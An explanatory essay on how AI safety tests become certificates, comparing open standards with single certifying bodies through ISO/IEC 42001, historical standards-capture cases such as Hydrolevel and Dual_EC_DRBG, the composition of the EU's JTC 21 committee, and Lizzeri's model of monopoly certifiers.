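# Open standards and certification monopolies in AI safety measurement

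## From a safety test to a certificate: who does what

An AI safety test is a set of questions or tasks used to see how an AI system behaves where its behaviour could do harm. For example, a test might check whether the system will explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen or help a stranger break into a hospital's computers. Developers and researchers used to run such tests mostly for their own purposes. Now corporate buyers want evidence of safety before they sign contracts, and legislators have begun to write testing and auditing duties into law. The AI industry therefore faces questions that makers of boilers and medical devices faced long ago: who may write the tests, who may run them, who may copy or change them, and whose certification of the results is accepted.

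Some people want safety measurement methods that anyone can read, re-run and change, while others want a single body whose certificate means the same thing everywhere. The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because a certificate rests on several pieces of work by different people, and one piece can be open while the next is exclusive. To trace these pieces, suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and a hospital would like to rely on that claim.

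### Five layers under one percentage

Certification rests on a standard, which is a written, agreed statement of what testers should measure, or what a product must meet, and how. For the refusal claim, the standard has to settle which requests count as dangerous and what counts as refusing, including whether a model has refused if it declines, apologises and then supplies half the recipe. It also has to settle whether testers may disguise a request or try it ten times, and what percentage is good enough. These decisions take expert knowledge and a fair number of value judgements. The finished standard may still have no pass mark. NTIA (2024), in *Role of Standards*, pointed out that a standard can offer ways to measure a risk without fixing the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Under such a standard, 98% is neither a pass nor a fail, so a buyer cannot read compliance as proof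 that anyone has managed the risk acceptably.

Who controls this layer depends on what counts as a standard. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi adopt the definition used by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, which requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. They also mention a wider definition that would include standards from business consortia and open-source communities. The difference matters because much AI testing has developed outside the formal process. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies that build and sell AI are key players in designing the evaluations. They argue that describing an evaluation in the language of standards lends it a legitimacy that real standards get from consensus among experts in the subject. The looser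 sense of a standard, a written and agreed statement, is still more useful for AI, provided one keeps asking who agreed to it.

Next, someone has to turn the standard into test material: the questions or tasks, the code that runs them and the scoring rules. The code includes the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and collects its answers. In a mature industry the standard might already be detailed enough to work from, but Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards for advanced AI are not and need technical specifications beneath them. Suppose a committee agrees to test "requests for help with biological weapons", and two teams each write 500 prompts. If one team writes blunt prompts and the other subtle ones, the same model could score 98% with the first set and 80% with the second, even though both teams followed the standard. Whoever writes the prompts therefore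 has a good deal of influence over the score. At present that may be the developer, an engineering consortium such as MLCommons or a government AI institute. Roberts and Ziosi note that the consortia's and institutes' benchmarks and guidance often work much like formal standards. Whoever holds the prompts also decides whether to keep them from developers, who could otherwise train a model on them.

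Next, a laboratory runs the test material on one version of the model, with particular settings and filters, and gets back logs and a count, such as 980 refusals in 1,000 requests. ISO (2020) defines testing as determining characteristics of an object according to a procedure, so it does not include a verdict. Whoever has access to the model controls this step. That is often the developer, but it can also be a public laboratory. The US standards institute NIST, for example, has measured the accuracy of private companies' face recognition software since 2002 and published results, according to NTIA. Whether a second laboratory would also get 98% is a question of reproducibility, which has its own statistics.

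ISO classifies testers by their relationship to the provider and their interest in the product. A consultant who works on a developer's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even if they work off-site and are on another company's payroll. Second parties have a user's interest in the product or represent those who do, and ISO counts regulators among them as well as purchasers. A third party has to be independent of the provider and have no user's interest in the product. A government body that tested a model to protect the public might therefore well be a second party.

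The certificate is the fourth layer. Someone reviews the test report, decides whether it shows that the model meets the requirement (at least 95%, say), and issues a statement. ISO calls that statement a declaration when the developer makes it about its own product, and has no term for one made by a second party. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. It has a defined scope, the issuer can suspend or withdraw it, and it is not in itself a legal guarantee. The scope matters a lot for a model that its developer updates every few weeks, because the 98% result is for the version the laboratory tested, and the hospital may be using a later one. The certifier has obvious power, and so does the scheme owner, the organisation that maintains the rules for how certifiers assess. Under ISO's definitions, the two may be the same organisation.

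Last, the hospital may wonder whether the certifier is competent. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifier or test laboratory is. An accreditor examines the certifier's staff, procedures and conflicts of interest, but never the model. The British Department for Business and Trade notes in its guidance *Accreditation* that this is commonly described as "checking the checkers". The criteria depend on the job. The standards on NTIA's list include one for testing laboratories (ISO/IEC 17025), another for certifiers of products (17065) and a family for certifiers of management systems (17021). Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO tells customers that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

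At every handover between these layers, somebody with a stake in the result can influence it. The outcome is usually called capture, the steering of a standard, certifier or regulator towards the interests of those it should constrain, or of another narrow group. Without falsifying anything, a developer who wants to print "98%" could persuade the committee to drop a category of borderline requests, supply easier prompts itself, or submit a version with unusually strict filters. It could also try certification shopping, which means choosing the certifier, or the result, most likely to look favourable.

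### Four freedoms and three monopolies

"Open" is a slippery word in this debate, since people use it for at least four different freedoms.

The simplest freedom is the freedom to read a standard, and standards bodies often charge for it. NTIA found that the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards cited in comments it received on AI accountability cost more than $1,700 in total.

Freedom to use means that a laboratory or developer may apply the method without asking for permission. Patents can restrict this freedom, but copyright does not necessarily do so.

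Freedom to take part in revising a standard depends on who can see drafts and who can vote. NTIA found that only ISO/IEC members and people with access through a national member body could view the draft of at least one AI assurance standard, although the public could comment later.

Forking a standard or its test material means copying it, changing it and maintaining the new version independently. Programmers do this routinely with open-source code.

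An open standard is usually one that anyone may read, use and help revise. Permission to fork it, or publish an altered version, is a separate freedom, and in practice a standard can grant some of these freedoms without the others. For example, a company can post a refusal test online under a licence that lets anyone fork it, while giving outsiders no say in the official version. A committee may let delegates from dozens of countries debate every clause and still forbid them to publish an altered text.

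An organisation can have a monopoly over a standard's text, over certification, or over accreditation. A monopoly over the text usually comes from copyright, and means that nobody else may issue a version of it. A "certification monopoly" means that only one body's certificate counts, either because a statute names that body or because every large customer insists on its label. A monopoly over accreditation means that one organisation alone decides which certifiers are competent.

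Accreditation monopolies are normal in Europe. *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) requires each member state to appoint a single national accreditation body. Britain kept this arrangement after leaving the EU, and its sole body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). According to the Department for Business and Trade, UKAS is a non-profit organisation funded mainly by fees from the bodies it assesses. The law bars it from competing with them. A company also needs a minister's approval to put the word "accreditation" in its name.

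None of these monopolies implies the others. A legislature could put a refusal test in the public domain, including its prompts and code, and still require a certificate from one named agency before a model can enter the market. The text would be fully open, but there would be only one certifier. A university could re-run the test, get 91% where the agency had certified 98%, and publish the discrepancy. The certificate would still stand until the agency withdrew it, because ISO defines withdrawal as an act of the body that issued the statement. The opposite arrangement, a closed text with many certifiers, already exists.

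### ISO/IEC 42001, a closed text with many certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001 is currently the best-known certifiable standard in AI. A joint committee of ISO and the IEC produced it, and ISO (2023) sells the 51-page text for 225 Swiss francs. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM advertise their certification to it. An article from CEPA, a Washington policy institute, calls it AI's first "global trust mark".

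ISO does not certify anyone or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. Private firms carry out the audits and issue the certificates. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds rules for those firms to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1, and accreditors also use it to assess them. ISO (2025) sells it for a further 159 francs. It covers conflicts of interest, what auditors must know, how much time an audit should take, and the suspension of certificates. ISO had received no notice of relevant patents when it published 42006, so a firm that has bought the standard may use it freely. The firm may not publish a modified version, however, because the copyright notice forbids reproduction without written permission, except where implementing the standard requires it.

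Accreditors such as UKAS sit above the certifiers. The British Standards Institution (BSI, 2025) announced on 17 November 2025 that it had become the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. Some accounts, including CEPA's, date this to January 2026, when BMTA's trade report *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) appeared. During its pilot programme, UKAS listed seven certifiers as close to completion and 12 more with applications under way. ISOQAR had its accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also announced one. UKAS reports on its page *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* that the pilot is over and applications remain open.

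An accreditor's monopoly also covers only its own country, so one certifier can answer to several accreditors. BSI already held accreditation for the same work from the Dutch national body, and in March it added a third from the American one, ANAB (BSI, 2026). The British government, though, recognises only UKAS accreditation for organisations operating in Britain, with exceptions such as mutual recognition agreements with other countries.

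The hospital may learn less than it expects about refusals from its supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which covers the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI work. ISO says it does not look at the details of specific AI applications. In CEPA's summary, a company has to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems, and an auditor checks that it does. The standard sets no common prompts and no required refusal rate. In principle, a developer whose model refuses 98% of dangerous requests and one whose model refuses 60% could both hold the certificate if their procedures were in order.

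Publicity can be less precise about this. When UKAS announced BSI's accreditation, it described the standard as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe". Good management may well make a safe system more likely, but a certificate that the management exists doesn't measure the system. Certifying the 98% itself would require a standard for refusals, matching test material, and a certifier competent to judge a model as a product.

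### The two positions

The case for openness is that a method deserves authority for as long as it withstands inspection by people trying to find its flaws. People outside the developer and the certifier have to take a percentage on trust if they cannot recompute it, and some of them (rivals, academics, people the system could hurt) have the best reasons to look for mistakes. AI methods also become outdated quickly, while an ISO/IEC standard takes roughly three years from proposal to publication, according to the figure NTIA cites. The British government has considered certifying the processes firms use to check AI systems, and ICAEW, in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, reports the concern that standards for such a young market could be too static. If anyone may change the text and the test material, a person who finds a flaw can publish a fix without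 waiting for a committee. If a company gains too much influence over whoever maintains the standard, users can switch to a fork.

The case for a single certifier begins with the hospital, which has no staff to re-run the tests and no wish to research the reputations of a dozen auditors. It needs a certificate it can take at face value. With one certifier, a developer whose model fails cannot take it to a more lenient one. "98%" can mean the same thing for every model on the market, and it is clear who is responsible when a certificate turns out to be wrong. European Accreditation's *Position on the revision of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 on accreditation* (2025) makes this argument for accreditors. It argues that one body per country gives clear responsibility, public oversight and uniformity, whereas competition would bring "accreditation shopping" and pressure to cut costs at the expense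 of rigour. European Accreditation is the association of those sole national bodies, and it is defending a single accreditor that oversees competing certifiers. The argument for a single AI certifier applies the same reasoning to the certifiers themselves, on the ground that a certifier who can lose a client by failing its model is under the same pressure as an accreditor who can lose a certifier.

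## How standards committees have been captured

The arguments for a single certifier and for an open method both depend on somebody having written a decent standard. A certifier needs a text to certify against, and an open method has maintainers who decide which changes go into the official version. Committees write most formal standards, and many of their members work for companies that the standard will help or hurt. Excluding those companies would probably make the standard worse, because they employ many of the experts, but including them gives them a chance to shape it in their own favor.

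### What counts as capture

Capture theory comes from *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the economist George Stigler, although Mueller and Yoo point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* (2025) that he did not use the word "capture". Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry wants things that only the state can supply, such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors and control over prices, while politicians want votes and money. A favourable rule may be worth a fortune to each of a few firms and cost each voter a few dollars, so the firms organise and most voters never hear about it. In one test, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold back their new rivals. The limits tended to be looser where farms had many trucks, and where railways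 mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

Evidence of this kind shows that rules match somebody's interests, but good rules can do that too. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought scholars had become too quick to diagnose capture. They define regulation as captured when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. In his chapter on detecting capture, Carpenter says that anyone alleging it should provide a defensible account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better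 off with no regulation or an entirely new system, from weak capture, where the regulation is worse than it should be but still worth having.

Stigler was writing about governments, but Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards for AI, accept that standards committees have similar weaknesses. The best-informed members can favour design choices that raise a smaller rival's costs, and the others may not understand the technology well enough to notice. Large companies can also pay specialists to work full-time on standards, while a charity struggles to send one person. Mueller and Yoo concede that corporate influence may be stronger on committees than in government, because companies on a committee take part in the decision instead of lobbying the people who make it. The clearest evidence of how companies use that position comes from cases where somebody later obtained the correspondence.

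### Hydrolevel and the power to interpret

The Supreme Court's opinion in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) describes a dispute over one paragraph of the boiler safety code that the society (ASME) publishes. By the time of the case, 46 American states and nearly every Canadian province had adopted the code. The paragraph covers low-water fuel cutoffs, devices that stop the fuel supply when the water in a boiler falls too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s a small firm, Hydrolevel, began selling a cutoff with a short time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

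John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted and interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay satisfied the code. McDonnell & Miller sent the letter, and an ASME employee routinely passed it to the subcommittee chairman for a reply, so Hardin answered an enquiry he had helped to write. ASME's procedures let him do this without consulting the rest of the subcommittee, provided he treated the reply as unofficial.

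The reply, sent in April 1971 on ASME's stationery, warned that a time delay would leave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The code allowed a delayed cutoff if it still stopped the fuel by the time the water reached the prescribed mark. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel heard about the letter months later from a former customer and asked ASME for a correction. By then James had become chairman of the subcommittee. He stayed out of its vote on the complaint but helped to draft part of the answer, which said that ASME had not intended to ban time delays and left much of the original warning in place. Hydrolevel's sales did not recover, and it did not survive as a business. After the *Wall Street Journal* wrote about the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and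 cleared James, apparently without knowing that he had helped to prepare the original enquiry. His role came out at Senate hearings in 1975, four years after the letter. Hydrolevel sued that year, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done with its apparent authority.

This case passes Carpenter's test fairly easily. McDonnell & Miller gained, its officials planned the manoeuvre, and customers turned Hydrolevel away because of the letter. The code's wording never changed and anyone could read it, but this did Hydrolevel little good because the damage came from a private reply about what the code meant. A public register naming who sent and answered each enquiry might have exposed the arrangement within weeks. ASME later began publishing its interpretations. An AI safety standard will need many such interpretations, for instance on whether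 a half-answered request counts as a refusal, and whoever gives them will have some of the power Hardin had.

### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

The steel companies in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) did little to hide their actions. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 Indian Head, which made plastic conduit (tubing that protects electrical wires in walls), proposed that the next edition permit plastic conduit as well as steel. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting.

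Anyone could join the association and vote. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests agreed to fill the meeting with new members. They recruited 230 people. Allied alone signed up 155, including a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. The steel group spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' memberships and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical papers, and none spoke. The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390.

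Indian Head was in the room, so it knew without a whistleblower that something odd had happened. It appealed to the association's board, which replied that the steel group had got around the rules without breaking them. Indian Head sued in 1981, and the lawsuit revealed the details of the recruitment. Allied argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, since governments adopt the code, and that antitrust law does not punish lobbying. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1988, eight years after the vote. It held that a company with a financial interest that helps decide a private association's standard is not immune from antitrust liability for the harm the standard itself does in the market.

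The jury found that Allied had subverted the association's process, although it had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. People who capture a committee may sincerely think they are protecting the public, so an accuser needs to look at what they did as well as what they believed. The damage to the standard was temporary but took years to undo. The association refused Indian Head an interim amendment because it did not think the matter urgent enough. Its 1984 code then allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys, and its 1987 code allowed it in all buildings.

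Open documents made almost no difference to the outcome, because the recruits didn't read them. Open participation, which supporters of open standards usually count as a safeguard, let the steel companies bring in votes. An AI testing consortium that gave a vote to anyone who registered would have the same weakness unless it limited how many votes one interest could bring.

### Office Open XML and the national bodies

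Each country votes at ISO through its national standards body, so a company that wants a standard approved there has to persuade those bodies. In 2007, Microsoft wanted ISO to approve its office document format, Office Open XML. Governments had begun to ask for office documents in standard formats, and ISO had already approved a rival format, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun supported. Ecma International, an industry association, had adopted Office Open XML as a standard in December 2006. Ecma then submitted the text, more than 6,000 pages long, to the joint technical committee of ISO and the IEC under a fast-track procedure that gave national bodies five months to review it and vote.

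Approval required support from two-thirds of the voting countries that participate fully in the joint committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes against. In September 2007, ISO announced that the draft had failed on both counts, with 53% support among full participants and 26% of all votes against. National bodies had submitted thousands of comments, which Ecma reduced to about a thousand by removing duplicates. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to settle them, but had no time to discuss each one and dealt with most in a single written ballot. Countries then had a month to reconsider their votes. In April, ISO reported that the draft had passed, with 75% support among full participants and 14% of all votes against.

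The clearest evidence of improper pressure comes from Sweden. More than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft's business partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before its August 2007 vote and helped turn it into a yes. A Microsoft employee had written to partners suggesting that they could expect marketing support if they took part. Microsoft acknowledged the message and called it a mistake. Within days the Swedish institute annulled the vote, officially because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. In Norway the standards body voted yes in the final round although most of its technical committee objected, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned in protest. South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed against the approval, but the management boards of ISO and the IEC decided not to take the appeals further.

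It is harder to judge whether this was capture than it was in the two American cases. Microsoft wanted to win and gained from the result, since it could now offer governments an ISO standard. But the swing in votes has other possible explanations. Ecma had agreed to many changes to the draft, and a national body could reasonably have thought that a published description of the world's most common document format was better than none. IBM was also campaigning hard against approval. A British user group asked the High Court to review BSI's change from no to yes, and the judge refused. The Swedish episode shows an attempt to pack a committee, but no court or official inquiry established that such attempts decided the international result.

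Because the draft was public, volunteers around the world could go through it, and they found real faults, including a spreadsheet rule that treated 1900 as a leap year. Many of their objections reached the committees and led to corrections. The arguments inside national committees were much less visible. Outsiders mostly learned about them from leaks, blogs and angry participants, and could not check why a country had changed its vote the way they could check the draft.

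### Dual_EC_DRBG, a weakness in plain sight

Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess. In June 2006 NIST published Special Publication 800-90, a standard with four methods for generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, which also helps write government cryptographic standards.

The method uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The standard gave two fixed points, P and Q. The generator starts with a secret number s, computes sQ, and outputs the x-coordinate with 16 bits removed. The x-coordinate of sP then becomes the next secret number.

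Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. They can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, one of which gives sQ. They multiply each candidate by d, and the correct one gives the generator's next secret, because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. A little more output shows which candidate was correct, and they can then predict everything the generator will produce, including encryption keys. Somebody who doesn't know d gains nothing from reading the standard and can't tell whether anyone else knows it.

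The first warnings came before the final text was published. In January 2005, two employees of the cryptography company Certicom filed a patent application describing how such a trapdoor could work and how to avoid one. Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian cryptographer, told NIST in early 2006 that the output was measurably biased, and two Dutch researchers then published a practical way to detect the bias. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly described the trapdoor at a cryptography conference. They did not accuse anyone of planting it, and they could not tell from the text whether anyone had.

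NIST left the method in place for six more years. The standard explained how users could generate their own points, which would have removed the danger, but a product had to use the published points to pass the government's FIPS 140-2 certification. Many engineers ignored the method because it was far slower than the alternatives. RSA Security, however, made it the default in a widely used software library, so customers could depend on it without choosing it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that included making the method the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

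Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, finally changed NIST's position. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST advised against using the method, and in April 2014 it announced the method's removal. Records NIST later released show that one of its own staff had asked in 2004 where Q came from, and was told that the NSA did not want the matter discussed. In 2014 NIST's outside advisers recommended that it have enough expertise of its own to reject the NSA's advice. The NSA's research director later called the agency's continued support for the method regrettable, but did not admit to a trapdoor.

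If the reporting is right, an intelligence agency captured the standard for its own mission, not for any industry interest, and gained the ability to read traffic whose encryption it would otherwise have had to break. The number d, which would settle the matter, is still not public. Open documents helped outsiders find the possible flaw within about a year of publication, but could not establish intent. Only NIST could withdraw the method, it had no duty to answer the critics, and the certification rule discouraged the obvious repair. Publishing an AI safety test would leave a similar gap if readers could see the questions but not find out who chose them or which ones were dropped.

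### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21, the committee that writes standards for the EU's AI Act, now faces similar accusations. Two private European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in 2021. Its work has unusual weight because a company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Most claims that large technology companies dominate the committee come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said they were involved. Of these, 54 came from corporations and 24 from consultancies (together 55%), 23 (16%) from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

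CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list, so the researchers built one mainly from LinkedIn. They searched for variations of "JTC21", added people whom others had tagged in posts, and checked other online profiles. They admit that the list is incomplete and that they could not confirm every claim. They see no reason to think the self-reporting is biased, but it may be, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more to gain from advertising a seat than a civil servant does.

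The list is missing many names. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reports more than 200 registered experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports more than 300. If there were 200 and the 143 listed names are all correct, the share from corporations and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% (if none of the missing experts belonged to that group) to 68% (if all of them did). With 300 experts, the range would be 26% to 78%. The true figure is probably not near either end, but the list alone is not enough to establish a majority.

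In the same January 2025 response, the European Commission conceded that industry still made up the majority of participants, and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. But thirteen months later, it told the EU's Ombudsman that a questionnaire launched inside JTC 21 in March 2025 showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The reply does not include a response rate, and the results are on an internal platform that the public cannot access.

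The disagreement may depend largely on the word "independents". A self-employed consultant could easily tick that box, but Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants with corporations, arguing that they need not disclose who pays them. Taking the 24 consultants out of its corporate count lowers the corporate share from 55% to 38%, so the two sides could be describing much the same committee. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to fill in a questionnaire from the task group on inclusiveness, which a trade union representative chairs.

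A headcount is only a rough guide to power. A draft standard passes from the committee to a public enquiry and then to a formal vote by the national standards bodies (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). A company with offices in several countries can join several of those bodies. Some bodies publish the membership of their AI committees, and Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats in France, Britain and the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries give similar opinions in a meeting, and later realising that they shared a line manager. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text. If so, five active company employees would have more influence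 than fifty inactive members.

In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) offer a less conspiratorial reason for the imbalance. Standards work is slow and technical, and large multinationals can afford to keep experienced teams on it, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to stay involved. They add that JTC 21 can adopt texts directly from ISO and the IEC, where the weaker European groups have even less influence.

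The Commission defends companies' role partly by arguing that they know the technology and will have to apply the standards, and that a conflict-of-interest rule like the one for its own expert groups would exclude every AI provider. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group on risk management and quality management, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in all the working groups. The EU helps to fund both organisations, but neither has a vote on the final text. The Commission also notes that it reviews each standard before citation, and for AI its own staff will do this instead of outside consultants. Mueller and Yoo add that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things and can limit one another's influence. That is true in many disputes, but all three groups might still prefer a standard with few firm requirements.

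The best evidence of actual influence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for which many AI companies already hold certificates. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for this item. Other members objected that the standard covers an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

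The companies did not fully get their way on this. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required, and the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the purpose. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that a separate European standard, EN 18286:2026, has since become the first harmonised standard for the AI Act to appear in the Official Journal. Meeting Carpenter's test would require evidence that company pressure weakened that final text, and neither side has produced a comparison of the drafts. The delay may have suited some companies, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that it was deliberate, but their suspicion is weaker evidence than the planning in Hydrolevel or the payments in Allied Tube. Heavy corporate participation in JTC 21 is well supported, but capture remains an allegation.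 It is more plausible at the international committee, where, according to the same expert, nobody had challenged the definition of risk.

The companies Hydrolevel and Indian Head had enough at stake to sue, and their cases put private letters and expense records into evidence. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system is unlikely to know that a committee softened a clause on bias, let alone be able to demand the committee's minutes. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents stay inside the organisations, and participants may not reveal who said what. The internal member list gives the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, which is the fact most relevant to the complaint.

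In September 2025, after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, from April 2026, the Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's cooperation but found that important questions about transparency remained. The Ombudsman asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission has any legal means to make the standards organisations open their process.

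## The case for a single certifying body, and what such bodies have done

An honest committee can write a good standard without settling who should certify against it. One body may become the only certifier because a law names it, because buyers insist on its mark, or because nobody else has the expertise, equipment or access to do the work. In AI, one evaluator would have exclusive access if developers let it test their unreleased models and gave everyone else only the public version. One of these advantages can also lead to another, since a legislator looking for a certifier to name will probably pick the one buyers already trust.

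### Five premises

The case for deliberately choosing one AI certifier rests on five premises, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

Perhaps the most attractive benefit of a single certifying body is comparable scores, which would let a hospital weigh one model's 98% against another's 95%. Most of this benefit comes from the shared method, though, and a second laboratory using the same test material and settings might well get the same numbers. If the sole certifier's method has a flaw, the flaw affects every certificate on the market, and no rival result will expose it.

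A single certifier also prevents developers from shopping around for a lenient one. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) warn in *Repurposing the Wheel*, a workshop report on lessons for AI standards from other industries, that certifiers without an accreditor above them may be inconsistent, and that firms may then seek out the most lenient. They propose accrediting the certifiers rather than keeping only one. A single certifier can still be lenient to every developer if it depends on their fees or if failing a famous company would be politically awkward.

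The case for a single certifying body also rests on secrecy. A good test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, so fewer holders should mean fewer leaks. If each holder had an independent 2% chance of a leak each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the yearly chance of at least one leak would be 2% with one holder and about 18% with ten. But the holder doesn't have to be the certifier, since one secure laboratory could keep the hazardous prompts and run them for several certifiers.

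Few people can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen, and a single body could pool these experts instead of leaving each certifier with one or two. But everyone seeking certification would then wait in the same queue, and fewer qualified people would remain outside the body to point out its mistakes.

The remaining premise, that everyone knows whom to blame for a bad certificate, only helps if someone can act on that blame. If no model can enter the market without this body's certificate, suspending the body would keep all new models out, and most governments would hesitate to do that.

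### Lizzeri's monopoly certifier

The comparability premise assumes that a sole certifier would want to publish informative results. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, the economist Alessandro Lizzeri (1999) modelled profit-seeking certifiers that find out what sellers know about their products and then choose how much to tell buyers. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and it can still take a large share of the total gain from trade.

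Suppose product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers would pay a price equal to a product's quality if they knew it. Sellers know the quality of their own products, but buyers don't, and they assume that any product without a certificate is worthless. Production and testing cost nothing. The certifier announces a fee and what its certificates will show, and it keeps to both.

The certifier could instead charge 0.5 and certify every seller who pays, whatever the quality of their product. If all sellers pay, certified products have an average quality of 0.5, so buyers pay 0.5 for any of them. The fee takes all of each seller's revenue, but a seller without a certificate would also earn nothing and so has no reason to refuse. A fee of 0.49 would give sellers a small reason to accept. At 0.5, the certifier earns the average value of the products on the market from each seller.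 No policy could earn more, because buyers won't knowingly pay more than the products are worth and sellers won't accept a loss.

A certifier earns less from more informative certificates. With a pass mark of *t*, a share 1 − *t* of sellers pass, and their average quality is (1 + *t*)/2. The certifier can charge them that average, so its income per seller in the market is (1 − *t*²)/2, which falls as the pass mark rises. If certificates show exact quality, only sellers whose quality exceeds the fee *F* will pay. Income per seller is then *F*(1 − *F*), which is never more than 0.25.

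| What the certificate shows | Sellers who buy it | Most profitable fee | Income per seller in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the seller paid | All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quality is at least 0.5 | Half | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Quality is at least 0.8 | A fifth | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Exact quality | Half | 0.50 | 0.25 |

This result depends heavily on buyers assuming that an uncertified product is worthless. When every product has a certificate, buyers never see an uncertified one that could prove them wrong. If they instead valued an uncertified product at 0.5, the empty certificate would add nothing and nobody would pay for it. A law banning uncertified products would have the same effect as the buyers' pessimism, since a seller without a certificate would again earn nothing.

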